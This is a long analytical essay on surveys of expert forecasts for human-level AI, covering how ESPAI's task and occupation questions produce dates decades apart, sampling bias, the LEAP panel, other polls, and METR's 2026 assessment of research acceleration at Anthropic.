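*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a first report on the second wave, gives the figures for 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues later gave the 2022 figure as 2060, also describing it as 37 years away, so the extra year is probably due to rounding. For the last wave, Portfolio reports 2042, from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

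Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date moved only two years earlier. The expected wait shrank by eight years, but six of those were due to the passage of time. The date moved much more between 2022 and 2023, when it became 12 or 13 years earlier in little more than a year. By the end of 2024 it had moved another five years earlier.

This drop is too large to be luck. Using the fixed-probabilities answers, Grace and colleagues found that a drop this big would turn up in about one in 10,000 surveys if opinion hadn't changed. Even respondents given the framing that produces late dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, closer than the 37 years in the 2022 combined forecast. The wording and arithmetic stayed nearly the same across the first three waves, so their distortions should largely cancel in comparisons between those waves. The trend towards earlier dates is therefore more trustworthy than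 any single date in the table.

### Asking the same people again

Each wave draws a new sample, so a change in the date could mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied. Telling which requires asking the same people again, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016; 84 replied, and 49 gave usable forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones.

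As a group, the 49 had given HLMI an even chance by 2062. When asked the same question three years later, they said 2076. Their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57, even though AI research had advanced in between. With so few people, the shift could easily be chance, and Zhang and colleagues found that it was not statistically significant. Still, there is no sign here that individual researchers were moving their dates closer before the release of ChatGPT. These studies include no comparable check on ESPAI's steep drop after 2022.

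In the same survey, 289 newly recruited researchers forecast an easier milestone than HLMI. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but they didn't have to be cheaper. The forecast should therefore have been earlier than the one for HLMI, but it was 2060, while the 2016 respondents' forecast for full HLMI, averaged the same way, was 2058. Researchers may have become more cautious by just enough to offset the easier definition. It seems at least as likely that many respondents have a general idea of "human-level AI" in mind and give much the same date whatever definition they are given.

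Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same 2016 answers that gave AI Impacts 2061 because they combined the answers differently. They took the median of all the fitted shapes and the median of all the fitted scales, then drew one gamma curve with those two values, instead of averaging the probabilities. They preferred this method because there was evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts and because outliers affect it less. The resulting curve is steeper, with less probability on very early and very late dates, but its midpoint hardly moves.

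### Which choices matter

Adamczewski went through these steps for the 2023 wave and changed four of them. He rated how much each change matters and how sure he was that it was an improvement.

| Change | Impact | His confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Show how widely respondents differ | High | Very high |
| Combine the questions on all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (FAOL) | High | Moderate |
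| Take the median of the probabilities, not the mean | High | Very low |
| Use flexible curves that pass through all three answers | Minimal | High |

Despite the bad fits, the aggregate hardly changed when Adamczewski tried his own flexible curves, several traditional alternatives to the gamma and both ways of measuring closeness. He says he doesn't fully understand why. One likely reason is that most of the individual fits were acceptable.

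The choice between mean and median matters more, mainly at the early and late ends of the curve. The median uses the middle respondent's probability for each year. In the panel of three, this is always Ben's, so the aggregate becomes Ben's curve, with 10% after 3 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 66. The mean gave just under 2, 18 and 175 years, so switching to the median moves the midpoint by two years and the 90% point by more than a century. In every ESPAI milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median probability was likewise lower than the mean at first and higher later.

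The best way to combine forecasts depends on how seriously one takes extreme answers. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 1% and 10%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the first lowers her forecast to 0.1%, she now considers the event a tenth as likely, yet the mean falls only to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the "geometric mean of odds", which multiplies the two people's odds and takes the square root. Converted back to a probability, it would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%.

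This method fails on ESPAI's data because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the whole result. Adamczewski tried capping the extremes and found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% were 10% and every one above 90% were 90%. He considers this an extreme degree of distrust, since half the respondents are asked when HLMI will be 10% and 90% likely. But if researchers who answer 0% are overconfident, it is sensible to ignore some of their certainty. He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

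His combined estimate nevertheless looks very different from the published one.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2023 forecast, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including FAOL, for which respondents give far later dates. For HLMI alone, Adamczewski's methods give a date for a 50% chance close to the one AI Impacts found. The largest change in the reanalysis therefore comes from a decision about what the question means. Adamczewski considers the two milestones similar enough to justify a single estimate, and he worries that readers given two will pick the one that suits them. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 results, seven reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

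The objection is that if respondents understand tasks and occupations as different things, 2073 is not the date for either one. He acknowledges that some readers will prefer to keep the questions separate, but replies that AI Impacts already combines the two framings, which also give different answers.

The change Adamczewski is surest of is shading the range that contains the middle half of respondents, which requires no new estimate. For 2048, this range runs from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations. For 2103, it runs from 25% to 100%. Part of this spread comes from the different forms people filled in. No single year can convey the spread, so he suggests quoting two points, "unlikely" (20%) by 2048 and "probably" (80%) by 2103.

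In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommended the work to anyone interested in how to collect and present experts' estimates, and it planned to use his code for later waves. Portfolio's account of the 2024 results still gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL instead of one combined headline date. The choice of curve and average barely shifts the midpoint, so 2042 should be comparable with the earlier HLMI dates whichever version of the analysis produced it.

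### When the forecast is about a vote

Even when a survey's arithmetic is simple, readers can mistake what its numbers measure. This happened in 2025 with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant. The average expert's figure was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Institute first reported the 23% as experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

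The panellists had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. No official statistic will ever show whether progress was "rapid", so the Institute uses the panel's later verdict to settle who was right. But a predicted share of the vote is not a probability, since a party that expects 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of winning.

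Two experts could both answer 23% and mean different things. One is confident that AI in 2030 will be impressive but patchy, and expects 23 in every 100 panellists to overestimate it and call progress rapid. She gives almost no chance to the rapid scenario itself. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panellist will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise none will. Both answers look the same in the published figure, so readers can't work out from it how likely experts considered rapid progress.

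The original wording had another fault. Panellists would choose the scenario closest to reality, even if some of its details had not come true. For example, "rapid" could win the vote if AI did years of research in days but could not write a Pulitzer-worthy book.

Readers raised both points in public, and the Institute corrected its report to match the question the experts were asked. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

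## Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" get dates decades apart

ESPAI's most quoted date comes from a question about tasks. AI Impacts asks other respondents about jobs, and they give far later dates. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do all tasks (HLMI) by 2047, while the 774 researchers asked about all occupations (FAOL) put the even chance at 2116.

The gap has appeared in every wave. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three, and Portfolio gives those for 2024.

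| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2022, AI Impacts first reported a date of 2059 for tasks, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for occupations moved 28 years later, while the date for tasks barely moved. Both dates have since moved much earlier, and the gap between them has nearly halved.

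AI Impacts randomly assigns the questions, so the two groups should have similar opinions on average. The gap appears both when respondents name years and when they name probabilities, so that difference in format doesn't explain it either. Adamczewski tabulated the median raw answers for 2023.

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
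| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The 2116 date for all occupations falls between two camps, and few respondents seem to hold the view it suggests. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities individuals gave for all occupations being automatable by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. He found no such split for tasks. The two question formats probably cause some of the split, since people who named years typically put the chance at 90% within a century, while people who named probabilities typically gave only 10% at 50 years. The average curve for occupations also has a very long tail. When Adamczewski reran AI Impacts' method, the curve didn't reach 80% until 2843.

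### Why the dates should agree

HLMI requires machines that can do "every task" better and more cheaply than people. FAOL applies the same standard to occupations, requiring that machines "could be built" to do every one of them better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

A bookkeeper matches invoices, chases late payers and prepares the tax return. Deciding which of these to do first, noticing when a supplier's figures look odd and explaining the accounts to the owner are also tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than she can, nothing in her job is left for her to do, unless the job includes something that isn't a task. The same is true of every other occupation, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems to imply full automation of labor (FAOL).

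On a literal reading, the date for all occupations (FAOL) should be no later than the date for all tasks (HLMI), and if anything earlier. FAOL requires only that somebody could build the machines, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. "Every task" may also cover things that belong to no occupation, such as looking after one's own children. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), their paper on the 2016 wave, even though their respondents had put them about 75 years apart.

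### Testing the explanations

AI Impacts tells only the people dating HLMI to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people dating FAOL can allow for a world war or a collapse in research. In 2023, people asked about tasks gave a mean chance of 34.7% within 20 years, and people asked about occupations gave 12.3%. If the two groups otherwise agreed, those asked about occupations must have seen roughly a 65% chance (1 − 12.3/34.7) of a disaster that would prevent full automation in that time. Some of them may have had a war in mind, but it's hard to believe that researchers in general think a disaster is that likely.

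The dates for single occupations are more useful for testing the other explanations. Before dating FAOL, respondents date four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and date that. The paper on the 2016 wave breaks the answers down by where respondents took their first degree. The dates for two of the regions, in years from 2016, were:

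| Even chance of automating | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 41 | 31 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 74 | 30 |
| AI researcher | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 169 | 104 |

In both columns, the forecast date for automating AI research is decades after the date for HLMI, when machines can do all tasks. This is inconsistent if AI research consists of tasks. In the Asian column, it is also five years after the date for automating all occupations, which include AI research. That five-year gap may be noise, but the lag behind HLMI is much larger, at 50 years in one column and 79 in the other.

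The word "occupation" does not produce late dates on its own, since respondents gave early dates for truck drivers and shop assistants in these figures. Müller and Bostrom's older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives some support for this. It asked when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave an even chance around 2040 to 2050. That milestone was easier than FAOL, though, and Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, point out that over 40% of the responses came from groups specialising in AGI, who gave the earliest dates.

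Physical work doesn't look like the main reason either. Grace and colleagues suggest, from testing the questions, that people may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Yet the desk job has the latest date of the four occupations. When respondents in 2023 named occupations likely to be among the last automated, 91 chose one in computing or mathematics, 77 one in the sciences and 56 one in healthcare. Researchers seem to think that jobs like their own will last longest, perhaps because they know the hidden difficulties of those jobs best, or perhaps because they overrate their own work.

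Another possibility is that respondents ignore the instruction and forecast adoption. Even specialists with more time to read the question have made this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the definition. But if respondents were forecasting adoption, they should have put truck drivers later than AI researchers, because haulage firms have to replace fleets and satisfy regulators, while an AI company could use an automated researcher the day it was finished. The 2016 respondents put truck drivers first. Adoption may still explain part of the gap between the dates for AI researchers and all occupations in the North American column.

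Perhaps thinking about particular jobs brings obstacles to mind. A respondent who has just named the job she thinks will be automated last can't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents estimating a date for HLMI to name the hardest task, so they may just give their general sense of when "human-level AI" will arrive.

Concreteness alone can't explain the gap, however. ESPAI also covers 39 specific tasks, and in 2023 respondents gave all but six of them an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The most distant forecast was 27 years, for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Wiring a new house was 17 years away, and researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper was 19. The standard for these tasks was easier, because a task counts as feasible if a leading lab could build a system for it within a year, whatever the system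 costs to run. Even so, if picturing real obstacles could push a date out by 70 years, at least one of the 39 tasks should have had a much later date.

The remaining explanation is that an occupation seems to be more than its tasks. Someone dating "every task" may imagine a long list of separate items, while someone dating "AI researcher" may imagine years of choosing problems, abandoning dead ends, working with colleagues and answering for mistakes. These are tasks too, but they are easy to leave off the list. This explanation fits the dates best because it would explain why AI research gets a late date and shop work an early one, even though both are occupations.

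The data can't separate the effect of asking about tasks or occupations from an effect of question order. Everyone who gave a date for full automation of labor (FAOL) had already given dates for four occupations and thought of one that would be especially hard to automate. Nobody who gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had done so. AI Impacts could test for an order effect by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions, and by asking others to name the hardest task to automate before they give a date for HLMI. Giving both groups the same instruction about scientific disruption would also show whether that difference affects the dates.

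Writing for AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues say, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts," but they add that it would seem to be a framing effect if the two questions refer to the same event. According to Portfolio, the report on the 2024 wave still calls the reason unclear and says that differences in definition and format may contribute. Adamczewski, who combines the two questions, concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". That objection is reasonable, because nobody can say which of the two dates is the surveyed researchers' real opinion.

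AI Impacts has also openly favoured the earlier date. When Grace published the 2022 date for HLMI, she wrote that it "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL. One could argue for the later date because people dating FAOL have at least thought about some real jobs first. But their dates for those jobs have changed between surveys. Of the four occupations, only AI researcher was given an earlier date in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 one.

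### Not a seventy-year pause

If the dates describe a sequence, machines would learn to do every task some 70 years before they take over the jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect people to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations" while AI does the AI research.

Probably very few respondents expect a pause of decades between the two dates. The dates come from different people, so the pause appears only when their answers are compared. When ESPAI asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years. Someone who expected jobs to last 70 years beyond HLMI would have given much less than 50%. Most of the gap therefore disappears when the same question covers both tasks and professions.

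The gap between 2042 and 2098 shows how much experts' answers depend on the question they are asked. This matters for anyone planning tax or pension policy around the surveys, because experts have not forecast a grace period between those years.

### Asking about shares of tasks

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee of Auburn University tried a third wording. They approached attendees at random at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and a smaller one in Prague about human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses.

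Instead of asking about all tasks or all jobs, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents what a task was, using the example of a lawyer: AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without being able to replace the lawyer. They also distinguished many narrow systems that cover the tasks between them from a single system that can handle them all. The median dates for an even chance were:

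| Share of paid tasks | Many narrow systems | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2050) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

The median respondent, asked directly, estimated that the share already feasible was 21.5% and would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one answer beyond 5,000 years, which the team counted as "never". All fifteen gave such an answer for both 99% milestones.

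By these estimates, the wait for machines to do 99% of tasks is twice as long as the wait for 90%, so a survey that asks about "all" tasks will get a much later date than one that asks about "nearly all". Respondents in 2018 could, without contradiction, have expected machines to do most paid tasks by the 2040s and doubted that machines would do all of them this century.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked explicitly about paid work, yet their date for 99% of tasks (2068) is also much closer to ESPAI's 2016 date for all tasks (2061) than to its date for all occupations (2136). Mentioning paid work therefore probably isn't what makes FAOL dates so late. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and the 2018 milestones didn't require machines to be cheaper than people.

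These are percentages of kinds of tasks, not of jobs. The survey counts each kind once, whether ten people do it or ten million. If AI can do half of what ten lawyers do, their firm might keep five of them, or keep all ten and take on more cases. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that, by design, their study supports no conclusions about economic impact.

### What experts can be said to expect

In that wave, researchers asked about tasks gave 2042, which was 18 years away, and researchers asked about jobs gave 2098. So it is wrong to say either that experts expect machines to be able to do every job by 2042 or that they think machines are a lifetime away from doing all our work. Anyone who uses either date to describe when experts expect displacement should say which question it answers, and that it is a date for when machines could do the work.

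Researchers surveyed in 2024 gave earlier dates for both milestones than those surveyed in 2022, by 18 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations. In 2023, the average forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2027 and the occupations milestone by 2037. It also gave each milestone at least a 20% chance of not being reached by 2100. As a group, then, researchers considered both early and very late dates possible.

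Researchers also expect some occupations to become automatable long before others. In 2016 they gave truck driving an even chance of being automatable by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053, all well before their date for all occupations. The date for bookkeeping is the one that matters to the wholesaler's bookkeepers, who could lose their jobs decades before machines can replace surgeons or AI researchers.

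## Who is asked, and what dates each group gives

ESPAI surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. Dates can differ as much between groups of respondents as between wordings of the question. In spring 2026, the median expert on a standing panel expected AGI in 2050. That October, more than a fifth of the researchers in an online poll said that AGI already existed. The two surveys defined AGI differently, but they also recruited very different people.

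### How AI Impacts finds its experts

For the 2023 wave of ESPAI, AI Impacts identified people who had published papers at five AI conferences or in one journal, found contact details for about 20,000 of them and wrote to each individually. The 2022 wave covered only two of those conferences. Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept. Invitees also got an advance notice, many reminders and an offer of $50.

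In 2023, 15% of the people contacted answered at least one question. AI Impacts again wrote to tens of thousands of people for the 2024 wave and got 1,580 replies, which implies a response rate of about 10% or lower.

A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 15% of invitees reply, and 40% of those expect HLMI before 2040. That is 6% of all invitees, and the views of another 85% are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. In practice it will be close to 40% unless the people who didn't reply hold different views. If they do, the survey has non-response bias.

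Grace answers complaints about the response rate by saying it's normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers, larger than ESPAI, had a response rate of 4%. This is a fair defence of how AI Impacts ran the survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have an unrepresentative sample.

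Grace has better evidence on whether the sample is biased. Critics suspect that people who fear an AI catastrophe are more willing to take part. Grace agrees that they probably are, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

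Unconcerned people also did not quit the survey when they saw the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. Grace calculated that the median answer would still have been 5% in the worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents left early and the next least worried 5% skipped the question.

Critics have raised three other objections:

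- AI Impacts might want results that please its funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.
- People unused to probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In one earlier study, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that somebody who thinks the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result.
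- Nobody has a sound technical basis for forecasting AI. Grace largely accepts this and calls the answers rough estimates, but points out that governments have to act on somebody's guess.

All of this supports the 5% risk figure better than it supports the dates. The risk figure is a median, so it would hardly change if a small group of enthusiasts dropped out. ESPAI's early probabilities, such as the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, depend heavily on the minority who expect HLMI very soon. If those people were also more likely to reply, the 10% figure is too high, and Grace's checks on the risk answers would not reveal this.

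Comparing the people who replied with those who didn't helps show whether non-response skewed the dates. AI Impacts looked up basic details for many of the non-respondents in 2023. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only a tenth of the people invited. Even if women's dates were on average ten years later than men's, correcting for the shortfall would move the overall average by about four months. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so correcting for their lower response rate would make ESPAI's date earlier.

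AI Impacts probably also reaches too few people at the companies that build the most advanced models. It finds researchers through their publications, and these companies keep much of their work secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "most research happens within the frontier labs", where outsiders can't easily judge its speed. Company researchers were the more confident of Field and colleagues' interviewees, so a fuller sample would probably give earlier dates. Grace found that industry and university respondents each gave a median risk of at least 5%, but this compared risk estimates rather than dates, and "industry" presumably includes many firms that have never trained a leading model.

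### An audience that came to hear about extinction

A survey at a Harvard book event shows how much self-selection can shift an answer when nobody tries to prevent it. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before and after he spoke, the audience could answer a question adapted from ESPAI about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) analysed the 89 people who answered both times. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. The researchers surveyed in ESPAI had given a median of 5% to the version of the question that Kestin and Soares adapted.

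Self-selection doesn't explain the whole difference. Unlike ESPAI, Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also offered seven ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later.

Another of their questions asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters had already put the same statement to other groups, so differences in wording don't affect the comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted between those years, but that probably doesn't explain most of the 53-point gap between the two Harvard surveys. People who attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title have usually already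 thought about the matter and formed a view.

The talk also changed some answers. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it, but that group is too small to prove anything.

ESPAI's invitation is worded neutrally to avoid this kind of sample. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 was more vulnerable to this problem. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 64% of the delegates at a conference on AGI, the group that gave the earliest dates, completed the survey, compared with 31% of everyone invited.

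### Experts and the public have changed places

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, suspected that AI researchers outside the AGI community would be more cautious. In January and February 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written mostly by academics. Like Müller and Bostrom, he asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions. He too called this milestone high-level machine intelligence, though it is easier to reach than the ESPAI milestone of the same name.

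The AI authors gave it a 50% chance by 2061, the robotics experts by 2065, and the readers by 2039. For a 90% chance, the medians were 2109, 2118 and 2060. The last date on Walsh's form was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so the medians of 2109 and 2118 depend on how he treated those two answers.

Respondents also judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The readers picked 36.5 on average, the AI authors 31.1 and the robotics experts 29. Within each group, people who expected human-level machines later tended to pick fewer occupations. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared.

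The readers who took the survey were not representative of the public, however. 85% of the site's readers had a degree. The invitation to take the survey came at the end of an article about a program that beat some of the world's best poker players. The article also described an estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk. It may have attracted readers who were already impressed by AI, and it may have impressed the others.

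All three of Walsh's groups sorted the 70 occupations before dating human-level machines, and that order may lead to later dates in ESPAI's questions about jobs. This could be why Walsh's AI authors gave 2061 for "most professions", the same year that ESPAI's respondents had given in 2016 for every task. It doesn't explain the gap between his groups, since they all answered in the same order.

Nine years later, in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panellists when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, while the median member of the public said 2037. The public panel was probably more representative than Walsh's non-expert respondents. The questions are too different for a direct comparison with Walsh's, but we can no longer safely generalise that experts are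 more cautious than the public.

### LEAP's date and its condition

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

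LEAP's definition of AGI is much stricter than the one in most polls. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Such a system could do the work better than almost any bookkeeper and still be too expensive for a wholesaler to use in place of one.

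The Institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. The Institute also asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting them. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (half of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% on the experts' figures. These estimates are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

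LEAP's date is eight years later than ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, even though LEAP's machines don't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. This may be partly because LEAP's system must be on the market and a majority of the panel must recognise it as AGI, both of which could take years after a laboratory has built it. The economists and policy researchers on the panel may also expect slower progress than people who publish on machine learning. Neither reason alone is likely to explain the whole gap.

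Unlike ESPAI, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results can't be explained simply by a change in who replied. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

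### A quick poll, a forecasting site and the company heads

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 and got much earlier dates. Playtech reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The first two shares total 46.6%, so the median answer falls near the start of the three-to-five-year band, or around 2029.

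Cybernews's definition of AGI is loose enough that a respondent who read it generously could count today's chatbots. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Twenty-three people said AGI exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three people said AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough.

The sample is weak too. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, a sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. Playtech gives no response rate and describes the participants only as people who had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints (papers that have not yet passed review). Because the definition is so loose and the sample so small, the poll provides some evidence that many researchers no longer think AGI is remote, but very little evidence for the 2029 date.

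Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and enter forecasts, relies on people who enjoy forecasting, whatever their field. Its users can predict dates that are too late as well as too early. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than Metaculus forecasters predicted in 2021.

The heads of AI companies have been giving early dates for longer than most other groups. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI now aims to have an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that the companies expect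 AI research with no human direction or review to arrive between 2027 and 2028.

These executives see unreleased models and internal results that almost nobody in ESPAI or LEAP has seen, but they also have a financial interest in what they predict. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, and investors will pay more for a company that is about to automate its own research. An outsider can't tell from the date alone how much salesmanship went into it, so an independent look inside one of these companies is more useful than another executive's forecast.

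### The November report on Anthropic

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and employees. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The main finding is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

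METR used an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not rule out a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, and it guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers still mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls they said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

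The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week. In April 2025 it had named 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though its authors' median dates were later. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved some of their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI coding systems had improved faster than they expected. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, saying that the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all".

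Their milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which they define as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

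If METR is right that progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and that AI accounts for 80% of the excess, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their computer model, which simulates many possible futures. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up. In those, the median arrival of the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

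### Objections to the report and the forecast

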